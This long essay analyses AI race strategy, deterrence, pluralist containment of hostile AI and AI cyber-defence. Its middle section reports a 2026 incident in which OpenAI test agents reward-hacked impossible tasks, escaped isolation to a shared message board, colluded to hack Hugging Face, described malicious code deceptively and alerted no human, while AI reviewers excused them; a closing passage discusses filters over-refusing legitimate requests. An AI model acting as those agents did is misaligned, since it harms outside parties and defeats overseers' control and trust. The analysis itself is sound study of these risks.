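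That delay gives some idea of what a developer can do with a few weeks of lead. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving Claude's capabilities to safety, monitoring and related work, and more than 100 other employees are following them, according to UA.News. Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers to make the models harder to steal. Most of this work protects models from outsiders and will do much less to reveal whether a future superintelligence has the right goals.

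### Would rivals keep going at full speed?

A follower's speed depends partly on the leader, although the table assumes that a rival carries on regardless. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese developers save effort by following American ones. They learn which techniques work, distil American models and buy similar training data more cheaply. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be about 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't do this.

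If each month of American delay also slowed China by half a month, a twelve-month delay would use up six months of lead, slightly less than the current lead of about six and a half months. ChinaTalk expects that restricting American companies' computing power, or their use of AI to automate research, would use up a good part of the lead but probably not all of it. If the companies instead waited longer to release finished models, Chinese developers would have less to copy, so the lead might stay the same or even grow. That would allow more testing, but it wouldn't slow the growth of capabilities inside the companies.

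*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that computing power is a better measure of the American lead than months of progress. The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. As AI takes over more of the research, extra computing power will act like extra researchers, so a country with that much in reserve could slow down now and speed up later. The exact ratio is uncertain, and 80,000 Hours puts it at roughly 16 to one, but either figure would be a large advantage. That advantage depends on export controls, which the American government has been loosening.

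A lead also doesn't help if the country that holds it never feels far enough ahead to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and the policies she looked at implied that a bigger lead is always better. She thinks Americans keep finding new reasons to feel behind, such as China's electricity supply, which is about twice as large as America's. But industry uses almost two-thirds of that electricity, and power can't replace the advanced chips China lacks. If fear of China determines how large a lead Washington wants, extending the lead may never persuade it to slow down.

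### From a lead to a decisive advantage

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal advantage in models would become military domination, since factories, energy, minerals, engineers and alliances also matter in a war. If AI becomes so powerful that none of these matter, he adds, it is hard to see why the United States would still control it.

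Nuclear weapons make the conversion harder. To dominate a nuclear power, the leader would have to find and destroy its submarines and mobile missiles, or build a defence that no missile could get through. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such attempts, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, however, write that a superintelligence would have powers people have traditionally ascribed to gods. If so, human guesses about missile defence may be very unreliable.

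The leader and its rivals may still act as if the leader's advantage were decisive. Aschenbrenner's plan, as Rendall and colleagues read it, assumes that China would not attack before America finished building its system. America would then either intimidate Beijing into accepting its safety rules or disarm China and overthrow its government with acceptable losses. Intimidation would work only if China found the threat of being disarmed and overthrown credible, and carrying out that threat would mean war with a nuclear power.

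### If nobody can align it

*Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, an online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects the strategy at its second step. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that modern methods don't produce AI that does what its operators intend, however good their intentions: "The AI's preferences aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest." They say that aligning a superintelligence would normally take a lot of trial and error, but a mistake would leave nobody alive to learn from it. They consider AI engineers worse placed than the operators of the Chernobyl nuclear reactor, who had a well-understood machine and a safety manual, even though they ignored the manual.

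Amodei replies that people can build AI safely if they take enough care. He is right that care makes a difference with today's systems, since developers can do a better or worse job. But Yudkowsky and Soares are talking about superintelligence, and experience with weaker systems may not carry over. Still, they can't prove that alignment will fail. Their claim rests on how little researchers understand about what happens inside an AI, and that understanding could improve.

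A lead makes the difference only if alignment takes some extra time, but no more than the lead provides. If it took no extra time, even a careless developer would get it right, so alignment would be no reason to want a careful one in front. If it took 30 years, a careful developer with a two-year lead would fail along with everyone else. For a six-month lead to make the difference, alignment must be something careful developers can solve in six extra months but careless ones fail to solve. That may be the case, but nobody has shown that the difficulty falls in such a narrow range.

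Someone who expects alignment to be easy can still want the good guys to win, because a dictator could use an aligned superintelligence against everyone else. This argument, which is separate from the one about accidents, is the basis for Amodei's entente.

### If the plan provokes the rival

Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who campaigns on AI risk, calls the entente a "suicide race". A country can gain from winning an ordinary arms race, but he thinks both sides lose this one if either reaches the end, because developers will be able to build AGI before they can control it. He argues that if the West scales up quickly to win, China will almost certainly do the same, and both will neglect safety. He would let companies build any "tool AI" that people can control and meets national safety standards. AGI would have to wait until its developers could give quantitative guarantees, as makers of jet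 engines and nuclear reactors do. Each country would adopt such standards for its own protection, much as it regulates medicines.

Amodei answered the general objection about races in a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk. He worries about a race in which the United States and China are evenly matched at every stage, because then it would be rational for both to keep pushing. Restricting China's access to chips is meant to prevent that. The race model supports his view that close races are the dangerous ones, but it doesn't show how China would respond to the restrictions.

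Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* and its successor are both public, and The Decoder quotes his wish to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". A Chinese official who read this would have good reason to see an American victory as a threat to China's government, whatever Anthropic says about peaceful relations. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* points to another difficulty, which is that Amodei concedes the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's AI-enabled repression. A longer American lead would protect Americans from that government, but it would help people in China only if America also used it to weaken their rulers, which is the use Beijing has most reason to fear.

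One commenter on Tegmark's post thought the underlying disagreement was about which disaster is more likely, loss of control or permanent authoritarian rule. Someone who thinks loss of control is unlikely can reasonably accept some risk of it to avoid a worldwide dictatorship. But if nobody can control AGI, democracies that built it first would lose control of it and gain no protection from dictators. The national standards Tegmark proposes would be enough if every government agreed that AGI was uncontrollable, but a government that believed its own scientists could control it would have a reason to build it.

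### Sabotage as a deterrent

A rival that can't catch up might try to break the leader's system. This is the central idea of *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (an AI entrepreneur). The paper argues that if one state bids for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on the training run, then attack power plants and cooling systems, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after being attacked.

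Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states are already in roughly this situation, and they want to make it more stable. They propose that governments make clear what would provoke an attack and build data centres away from cities. If every state knows that its rivals can stop an attempt to gain dominance, none has much reason to try. Rendall and colleagues quote their warning about the alternative, a "global Russian roulette" in which several powers each accept a high risk of losing control so as not to fall behind.

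If this deterrence works, the plan for one system to stop the rest fails at its third step, because rivals would prevent any state from gaining the advantage. Deterrence could also help with alignment by giving both sides time that neither could safely take alone.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak in places, however. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas a state would have to decide from incomplete intelligence whether a training run had become a bid for dominance. Striking too early might start a war over an ordinary product, but waiting too long might leave the system able to defend itself. Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether cyberattacks would be enough. Destroying a data centre also leaves the researchers and their knowledge intact, so it might delay the project by only months.

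### What planning a pivotal act does to trust

The same fear can arise between companies. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argued in a 2022 essay on LessWrong that a developer does harm merely by intending a pivotal act. If a company plans to use its first powerful AI to shut down everyone else's, other companies and governments have reason to see it as a threat. They will share less with it and try harder to build powerful AI first. Some of its own staff may not want to take part, so it will have trouble trusting them. Critch agrees that the world may need some way to stop dangerous AI projects, but he would rather have many institutions do this together, with a company's AI helping to show them the danger, than have one company impose it.

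Supporters of a pivotal act can answer that trust is worth little if governments don't act in time. A developer that expects a careless rival to finish next month can't wait for a treaty. But it would have to be right about the rival, its own system's alignment and the consequences of attacking other people's property, with hardly any time to check. It would also have a strong motive to believe its system was ready.

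### Who controls the winner

If every step succeeds, one group can overrule everyone else on Earth. Aschenbrenner wanted America to win partly because he feared that superintelligence could make a totalitarian government permanent. But Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly could empower a dictator too.

Amodei shares some of this worry. In his January 2026 essay he listed AI companies among the dangers, which he admitted was awkward for the head of one. The Decoder reports that his main concern about autonomous weapons is that there would be too few "fingers on the button". Rulers have always needed many soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and some of those people can refuse, whereas an army of AI systems might obey every order. Amodei's answer is that democracies should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He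 doesn't explain who could enforce that rule against a government or company with a decisive strategic advantage.

Successful alignment makes this problem harder in one respect. If a system does exactly what its developers intend, they no longer depend on people who might refuse. Goertzel tried to address this by having the Nanny avoid anything most people would oppose and give up power after a fixed time. But someone has to write those limits before the system takes control, and if they get one wrong, the Nanny's inhibition against changing its own goals would keep it from correcting the mistake.

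In *AI #197*, thezvi describes a debate in December 2026 over what people would do with an aligned superintelligence. Many participants opposed handing the future over to AI, but many also realised that there would be strong pressure to do so and that the known alternatives all look worse in some way. He concludes that if nobody has a good plan even for an aligned superintelligence, it makes little sense to keep trying to build one.

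## Many AI systems that hold each other in check

Some people would rather no developer won the race than hope that a trustworthy one does. In *Two AI futures to choose from*, the technologist Ramez Naam calls the future with a single winner "Singleton" and the alternative "Plural". In the plural future, almost everyone has access to powerful AI from many sources, and safety comes from these systems and their users holding each other in check.

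People who want a future with many AI systems accept that someone will build hostile AI. They expect the well-behaved systems to outnumber the hostile ones and contain them, so a single alignment failure would not be fatal.

### Who would do the containing

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that good AI will defeat bad AI. In an online debate in 2019, he said that if an AI became dangerous, people could build a second one solely to destroy it. He expected the second AI to win if both had equal computing power, because it would be specialised, just as a virus can kill a far more intelligent human. But the hostile AI could equally be the specialised one that defeats a more intelligent opponent.

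In his July 2024 essay "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", Mark Zuckerberg argued that if everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to check smaller bad actors, much as Meta's AI catches less sophisticated abusers on its social networks. This works only while the good side has more computing power, so it offers little protection against a hostile state. Zuckerberg argued that such states would probably steal closed models anyway, so secrecy would mainly hurt small American companies and universities.

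Sam Altman made a similar case in a podcast interview reported in TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*. He said it was "much better for the world for there to be multiple AI efforts" that compete and take slightly different approaches. He had said much the same in 2015. He named two ways AI could go badly wrong: people could lose control of it, or one person, company or country could become far too powerful. Competition between companies directly addresses the second danger, but it helps with the first only if their systems can restrain each other. TechRadar also notes that he boasted in the same interview that OpenAI had the most users and the best technology.

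Naam considers concentrated power the greatest risk, a view he connects with his family's experience of dictatorship in Egypt. He compares AI to the printing press, which Pope Alexander VI wanted to control in 1501, rather than to nuclear weapons. He thinks competition between several companies with closed models already makes the world much safer, and that open-weight models add to that, though he doesn't insist that every model be open. He notes that many attackers today use closed commercial models whose safeguards they have bypassed. The printing press is a good comparison for AI as a tool, but a weaker one for AI agents, which, unlike a press, can do things their owners didn't choose.

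Many AI systems may emerge even if nobody plans it. In *Moltbook and the pluralist turn in AGI governance*, elsiejang1 reports that researchers at Google DeepMind argue that frontier models are too expensive for most tasks, so companies have an incentive to coordinate many cheaper, specialised agents. These systems would not necessarily keep each other in check.

### Copying the other side's strategy

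Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the most precise reason to think a well-behaved majority would stay a majority. He called it the strategy-stealing assumption, after a proof in game theory. Suppose the second player in noughts and crosses had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy, because an extra mark on the board never hurts. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have such a strategy.

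Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* applies the idea to a world in which people control 99 per cent of all resources and unaligned AI controls 1 per cent. The reasoning, which he credits to Jessica Taylor, is easier to follow with a split of 90 to 10. The people and their aligned AI can be divided into nine groups, each with as many resources as the hostile AI. If each group is as good at gaining influence as the hostile AI, all ten are in the same position, and each can expect to end up with a tenth. People can therefore expect to keep 90 per cent. This requires their AI to be able to do whatever the hostile AI does, but not to defeat it or be cleverer than it.

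Suppose the aligned side has 90 units of resources, and a hostile AI with 10 finds a way to double its resources every year. If the aligned side copies the method at once, the split stays at 90 to 10. If it waits a year, the hostile AI grows to 20 units while the aligned side still has 90. The split then settles at about 82 to 18, so a single late start still leaves the aligned side well ahead.

A permanent handicap is much worse. If the hostile AI's resources double every year while the aligned side's grow by only 50 per cent, the hostile AI overtakes it in the eighth year, despite starting with a tenth of the total.

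The argument also takes the 90 per cent for granted. Developers use similar training methods, so a hidden flaw in one method could misalign many companies' systems in the same way at the same time, leaving the majority misaligned from the start. Having many systems protects much better against one developer's mistake than against a mistake all developers make.

### Where copying fails

Christiano himself discussed many ways the assumption could fail. One is that attacking may take fewer resources than defending. Taylor's result concerns games in which the players divide a fixed total, but in a war they can destroy what they are fighting over. Suppose the hostile AI has 10 units of resources, the aligned side has 90, and each unit spent on an attack destroys ten of the other side's. The hostile AI spends 5 units and destroys 50. The aligned side copies the attack and spends half a unit to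 destroy the hostile AI's remaining 5. The aligned side now controls everything that remains, but that is only 39.5 units, so people have lost more than half of the 90 they started with.

Some attacks can't usefully be copied at all. If a hostile AI releases a dangerous virus, releasing another one protects nobody.

Aligned AI also has to obey the law, respect property and let people correct it, limits that hostile AI can ignore. In a 2022 essay, "What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?", the researcher Steven Byrnes assumed that someone had learned how to build a controllable AGI and asked whether such systems could protect everyone from uncontrolled ones. He was pessimistic, because much of the most effective defence would be intrusive or illegal, and people might not trust even a well-behaved AGI with enough power to carry it out.

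Critics of Christiano's argument also objected that if an aligned AI takes only actions its user can understand and approve, it can't copy a strategy too complicated for the user to follow. Christiano replied that users could give their AI broad instructions, such as gaining influence for them to use later, and could have other AI systems help them judge its plans. That would reduce the handicap, but users would then depend on some AI systems to judge whether others can be trusted. A hostile AI could also exploit people's mistakes, such as a misjudged decision to give it resources.

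Human goals may also be harder to serve. Training an AI to help people live well or make wise decisions is much harder than training one to increase a company's profits, because profit is easy to measure. If AI is better at pursuing measurable goals, people and systems that want only measurable things will gain ground on everyone else. An aligned AI must also spend some of its resources keeping billions of people alive and reasonably content, while a hostile one has no need for clean air, food or the consent of voters. Any of these differences could permanently handicap aligned AI and let hostile AI's share grow from 10 per cent to a majority.

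### Whether attack stays cheaper than defence

The offence-defence balance is how hard it is to attack compared with how hard it is to defend. In *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety*, PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, argues that attackers have the advantage in most of the areas that matter. An attacker needs only one flaw in a piece of software, while the defender has to find them all, and users can take months to install a fix. Viruses copy themselves, but people have to make and distribute vaccines. PauseAI also expects a far more intelligent AI to invent attacks that nobody has imagined, and concludes from this that defenders are at a disadvantage. But if nobody knows what the new technologies will be, they might also allow defences that nobody has imagined.

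These observations describe the balance at one moment, but it can change as both sides invest more. In "How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?" (*Journal of Strategic Studies*, 2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe found several cases in which extra investment first favours the attacker and later the defender. For example, when two small armies face each other across a long border, the defender leaves gaps that the attacker can slip through. If both armies grow, the defender can eventually cover the whole border.

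A simple calculation shows how this could work for software. Suppose a program has ten flaws, an attacker and a defender have the same chance of finding each one, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. If that chance is 5 per cent, the attacker has a 39 per cent chance of finding at least one flaw that the defender has missed. If better AI raises the chance of finding each flaw to 50 per cent for both sides, the attacker's chance of success rises to 94 per cent. At 99 per cent, the attacker's chance of success falls to 9 per cent, because the defender has repaired nearly every flaw. Naam expects this pattern, with intrusions getting worse in the near term and defence winning in the long run.

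For defenders to win eventually, they have to repair flaws promptly, and programmers have to add new flaws more slowly than AI finds the old ones. The number of flaws also has to be limited, and in biology there is no short list of weaknesses that doctors can fix once. Even if defenders would eventually win, society first has to get through the period when attackers have the advantage.

More AI isn't always the best defence. PauseAI notes that OpenAI withdrew its tool for detecting AI-written text because it was too inaccurate. PauseAI thinks digital signatures, which show where a text or picture came from, could help defenders more. They don't require the defender to have a better AI than the forger.

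### Would AI systems side with each other?

A majority of well-behaved systems can contain a hostile one only if they act against it, and they might instead do nothing or help it. Human conspirators need other people's help, and some of those people will refuse or reveal the plan. But an AI can recruit copies of itself, which may share its memories and will usually reason the same way.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, replied to this worry in a 2022 essay, "Applying superintelligence without collusion". He argued that collusion depends on conditions that developers can change. AI systems will find it harder to conspire if they have different training, knowledge and goals, can't communicate freely, and don't remember earlier dealings with each other. Developers can also reward a system for exposing another's faults. Each extra participant in a conspiracy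 might give it away, so Drexler thinks adding more systems makes people safer, provided the systems are really different.

Whether the systems make decisions independently greatly affects the chance that at least one will report a plot. Suppose each system has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it. With 100 independent systems, the chance that at least one will report it is 63 per cent, but with 100 copies that always make the same decision, it is still 1 per cent.

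### What the agents did to Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was an accidental test of what a large group of agents would do about each other's misconduct. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the best account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR and the third at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and written reasoning.

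OpenAI ran a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from the internet and from each other. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into that way, though nobody intended this. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and in doing so found a way to leave each other messages.

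About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part. Most agents in the test never found the board, so they never had to decide whether to join the attack.

The agents broke into Hugging Face mostly to learn how OpenAI would score their work, not to hurt the company. They could already produce the right answers without using the permitted flaw, but they believed a scoring program would read their records and fail them for doing so. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI hadn't set up any such check.

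Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious. Another continued the attack but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, and dropped the idea when a fourth vetoed it as manipulative. Such restraint was rare. One agent that continued the attack wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

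None of them alerted a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some decided that reporting wasn't their job or saw no way to do it, and others took their concerns to the message board instead. If 1,200 agents had each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting, at least one would almost certainly have done so.

The agents did keep each other in check in other ways. They gave some agents ownership of shared tools, let others veto risky steps, and began signing messages after one agent accidentally impersonated another. Almost all of these rules protected the agents' joint project rather than anyone outside it.

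Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the rest. This is a problem for Drexler's idea of rewarding informers, because a reward works only on a system that cares more about its own result than about the group's. But many of these agents believed they had already lost their chance of passing, so they were often sacrificing less than it seems.

People were also slow to notice. OpenAI says that on 27 June, during an earlier run of the test, an alert led its staff to agents using an improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't detect suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring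 never alerted the researchers running the test. One of the outside investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last one people get.

### What copies can tell us about rivals

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of one experimental OpenAI model, and the rest were copies of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Nearly all of Drexler's safeguards were missing. The agents could talk freely once they had found the message board, many had the same goal, and nobody had given them a reason to report each other. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained its agents to cooperate in certain situations. OpenAI adds that agents were already using an unauthorised message board while it was training the experimental model.

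The incident is evidence of what can happen when developers take none of Drexler's precautions, so it doesn't refute him. It is also weak evidence about whether Anthropic's Claude would report a hostile GPT agent or help it. Agents built on a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, joined the attack, but OpenAI made both models. Wijk and colleagues mention that other companies' agents have also set up unauthorised message boards, but those were separate incidents and don't show rival companies' agents working together.

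The investigators ran into a milder form of the problem. They had too many transcripts to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to analyse them. These agents often accepted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. In one case, an attacking agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and the reviewing agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewer suggested that the first had, if anything, been too harsh, because other agents on the message board had approved the submission. The investigators found no sign that the reviewers were lying but couldn't rule it out.

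Naam proposes that developers use each other's AI to check their own, which would avoid having a model review copies of itself. This safeguard is weaker if the companies' models make the same mistakes, and they may, because rivals use similar methods and some train their models on the outputs of competitors' models.

Naam would reconsider if a single model posed an extinction risk, and the attack on Hugging Face was nowhere near that serious. But one model can now act as many agents, and almost all of the 1,200 agents on the message board were the same model. A world with billions of agents could still depend on the judgement of three or four models.

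## AI as a defender: the evidence from cybersecurity

Attackers and defenders already use AI in cybersecurity, so there is some evidence on whether good AI can stop bad AI. Criminals and spies use it to find weaknesses in software. Since April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have run large programmes that use AI to find and repair those weaknesses first. The two sides' systems rarely operate directly against each other, because a defending model usually succeeds by helping to remove a flaw before anyone tries to exploit it.

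### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, along with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw that the model found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model found another flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

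Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to open-source groups. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

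According to the May update of Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version. Mythos Preview also helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, the update's only example of the model helping against an attack in progress.

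### Daybreak and the August letter

OpenAI launched its own programme, Daybreak, in May. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* calls it a more open alternative to Mythos, though OpenAI still decides who can use it. Daybreak Blue offers OpenAI's mainline models for common defensive work, and Daybreak Red offers specialised hacking models for more sensitive jobs. By September OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces.

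Governments also use AI for cyber defense. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, the European Union's cyber agency, Ukraine's digital ministry and the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland. The Polish team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the software of MikroTik routers. Its researchers directed the search and tested the results on real devices. MikroTik then released fixes, and the team confirmed that the fixes blocked the attacks it had observed.

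On 27 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Their letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, urges every organisation to treat its security weaknesses almost like an active emergency. It asks security companies to test their defences against the newest models, governments to pay to protect hospitals and water utilities, and AI companies to provide access, money and training. It doesn't commit any signatory to a specific sum or deadline.

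A week later, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) pledged $1 billion over six months in subsidised access, training and technical help. It gives priority to water and electricity suppliers, local governments, smaller banks, charities and the maintainers of open-source software. Many of them run old systems with few security staff.

Bomey and Sabin describe an Nvidia platform for monitoring agents, which is meant for a different problem. It might help when the threat is a company's own AI. Its value will depend partly on how people respond to its warnings. OpenAI's staff let their hacking test continue after the alert in June.

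### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

Finding a software flaw protects users only once they install a fix. Before that, someone has to check that the flaw is real and write the fix, and the software's maintainers have to accept and release it. AI has made finding flaws much faster, but most of the later steps still depend on people.

The table uses the companies' own figures to show how many flaws get through each step. The Anthropic column covers Anthropic's search of open-source software up to 2 November, and the middle column covers an OpenAI project with the security firm Trail of Bits. The last column covers a single OpenAI search of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

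| Step | Anthropic, open-source software | OpenAI, 65 open-source projects | OpenAI, Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 | 1,885 | 2,308 |
| Confirmed | 6,009 of the 6,376 that outside firms checked | — | 948 that give an attacker full control |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | — | Hundreds |
| Fixes written by OpenAI | — | 661 | 948 |
| Fixes released or accepted | 629 | 458 | 61 after ten days |

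Anthropic (2026) says on its public dashboard that human review limits how fast it can report flaws. Outside security firms had checked only about a sixth of the AI's findings. They confirmed 94 per cent of those, so most of the AI's reports seem to describe real bugs. Anthropic sent many other reports to maintainers without this check.

The next limit is how fast maintainers, many of them volunteers, can fix the flaws. In May, several said they were badly overstretched, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. By November, maintainers had fixed about 12 per cent of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Companies that repair their own code move faster. Customers of Claude Security, a tool based on one of Anthropic's public models, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

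OpenAI tries to help maintainers by sending a tested fix with the report. OpenAI's *Daybreak* reports that maintainers have accepted 458 of the 661 fixes (69 per cent) from its project with Trail of Bits. OpenAI now also sells a tool called Defense Factory, which investigates flaws in a customer's code and prepares fixes. The customer's engineers still review and test each fix, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026).

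Some outside experts distrust Anthropic's numbers. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's dashboard with its detailed ledger nearly five months into the project. The dashboard showed 421 fixed flaws, but he could find only 202 in the ledger. Claude also seemed to overrate the severity of the flaws. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but anyone can repeat his comparison. He still considers AI very useful for finding flaws.

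In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier goes further and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Mozilla's results are evidence against his claim. So is a report by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models. It found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated multistep attacks. But Anthropic itself says that models anyone can use already find large numbers of flaws, so attackers didn't have to wait for a model like Mythos to start.

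### How long defenders have

Restricting access to a powerful model gives defenders an advantage only until attackers get an equally good one. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cybersecurity tasks. Since nobody can keep these models from attackers, that gap is a rough estimate of how long the defenders' advantage lasts.

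Whether that is long enough depends on how quickly they patch systems. If the number of unpatched systems halves every month, 6 per cent remain unpatched after four months and less than 1 per cent after seven. If it halves every three months, 40 per cent remain unpatched after four months and 20 per cent after seven.

OpenAI's search for flaws in Linux gives a measured rate to compare with these assumptions. In mid-October, its AI agents found 2,308 possible flaws in 12 hours and reproduced 1,724 of them within 30 hours. They then built working attacks for 948 distinct flaws that would let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. The search cost $1.2 million, or $1,279 for each of these flaws. After ten days, maintainers had patched 61 of the flaws and were preparing fixes for another 43, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root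 exploits* (2026).

If maintainers kept fixing the same proportion of the remaining flaws every ten days, the results would look like this:

| Speed of repair | Unpatched after 4 months | Unpatched after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed: halves every month | 6% | Under 1% |
| Assumed: halves every three months | 40% | 20% |
| Linux, counting only finished patches | 44% | 24% |
| Linux, also counting fixes in preparation | 24% | 8% |

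The Linux figures are closer to the slow assumption than the fast one. They may be too pessimistic, because OpenAI's researchers were still checking and sending reports during those ten days. On 8 November Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said fixes seemed to be arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true" (ITPro, *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel vulnerabilities*).

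But the figures are also too optimistic in one way, because they count only fixes to the Linux source code. Companies that distribute Linux still have to pass each fix on, and users have to install it. If maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of the flaws after seven months, and users have installed each fix on 70 per cent of their machines, only 56 per cent of the original weaknesses across those machines are gone. A released fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, which makes machines without the fix easier to attack.

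Anthropic's results look worse than the Linux ones. Between Garrity's count and early November, the number of fixed flaws on Anthropic's dashboard rose from 421 to 629, or about 100 a month. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to fix the other 4,458 flaws Anthropic has reported. The two-week average that Anthropic gave in May for patching a serious flaw leaves out the flaws that nobody has patched yet.

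If AISI's range applies to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would match its April abilities between August and November 2026. Anthropic expected this to take a little longer, predicting in June that many other companies would have similar models within six to 12 months. By either estimate, most of the flaws Anthropic has reported will still be unpatched when attackers can search for them with an equally good model, unless maintainers work much faster.

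There are already signs of trouble. ITPro reports that Google's security researchers found the number of software flaws disclosed each month more than doubled between January and October 2026. Successful defence would also increase disclosures, since defenders look for flaws, but the number of flaws that attackers exploited rose similarly. According to an industry report cited by CyberScoop, organisations are also "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term.

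Each new model can also find flaws that earlier ones missed. Mozilla found 271 flaws in Firefox with Mythos Preview in the spring, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 more high-severity flaws in the autumn. The lower number might mean that Firefox has fewer flaws left to find, although the two searches used different models and possibly different ways of counting. Mozilla fixed the new flaws as well. A well-staffed organisation that controls its own software can apparently keep up, but a hospital with old equipment may not be able to.

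When an operator can't patch a machine without interrupting an essential service, the August letter recommends other controls that limit the damage. Anthropic recommends familiar measures such as multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in, and complete records of network activity. These make many attacks harder even if defenders haven't found the flaw involved.

### Who should have the model

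Hugging Face learned in July that its attackers could have better access to AI than its defenders. The safeguards on American models hindered its investigation because an investigator has to show a model malicious code and ask how it works, which looks a lot like asking for help with an attack. Hugging Face used a Chinese model instead, which helped it understand what had happened but didn't stop the attack.

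Better filters would help, but legitimate users far outnumber attackers, so most of what even a good filter blocks is legitimate. Suppose attackers send 100 of every 100,000 requests about hacking, and a filter blocks 95 per cent of their requests and 5 per cent of everyone else's. It stops 95 requests from attackers and lets five through, but it also stops 4,995 legitimate requests, which are about 98 per cent of everything it blocks.

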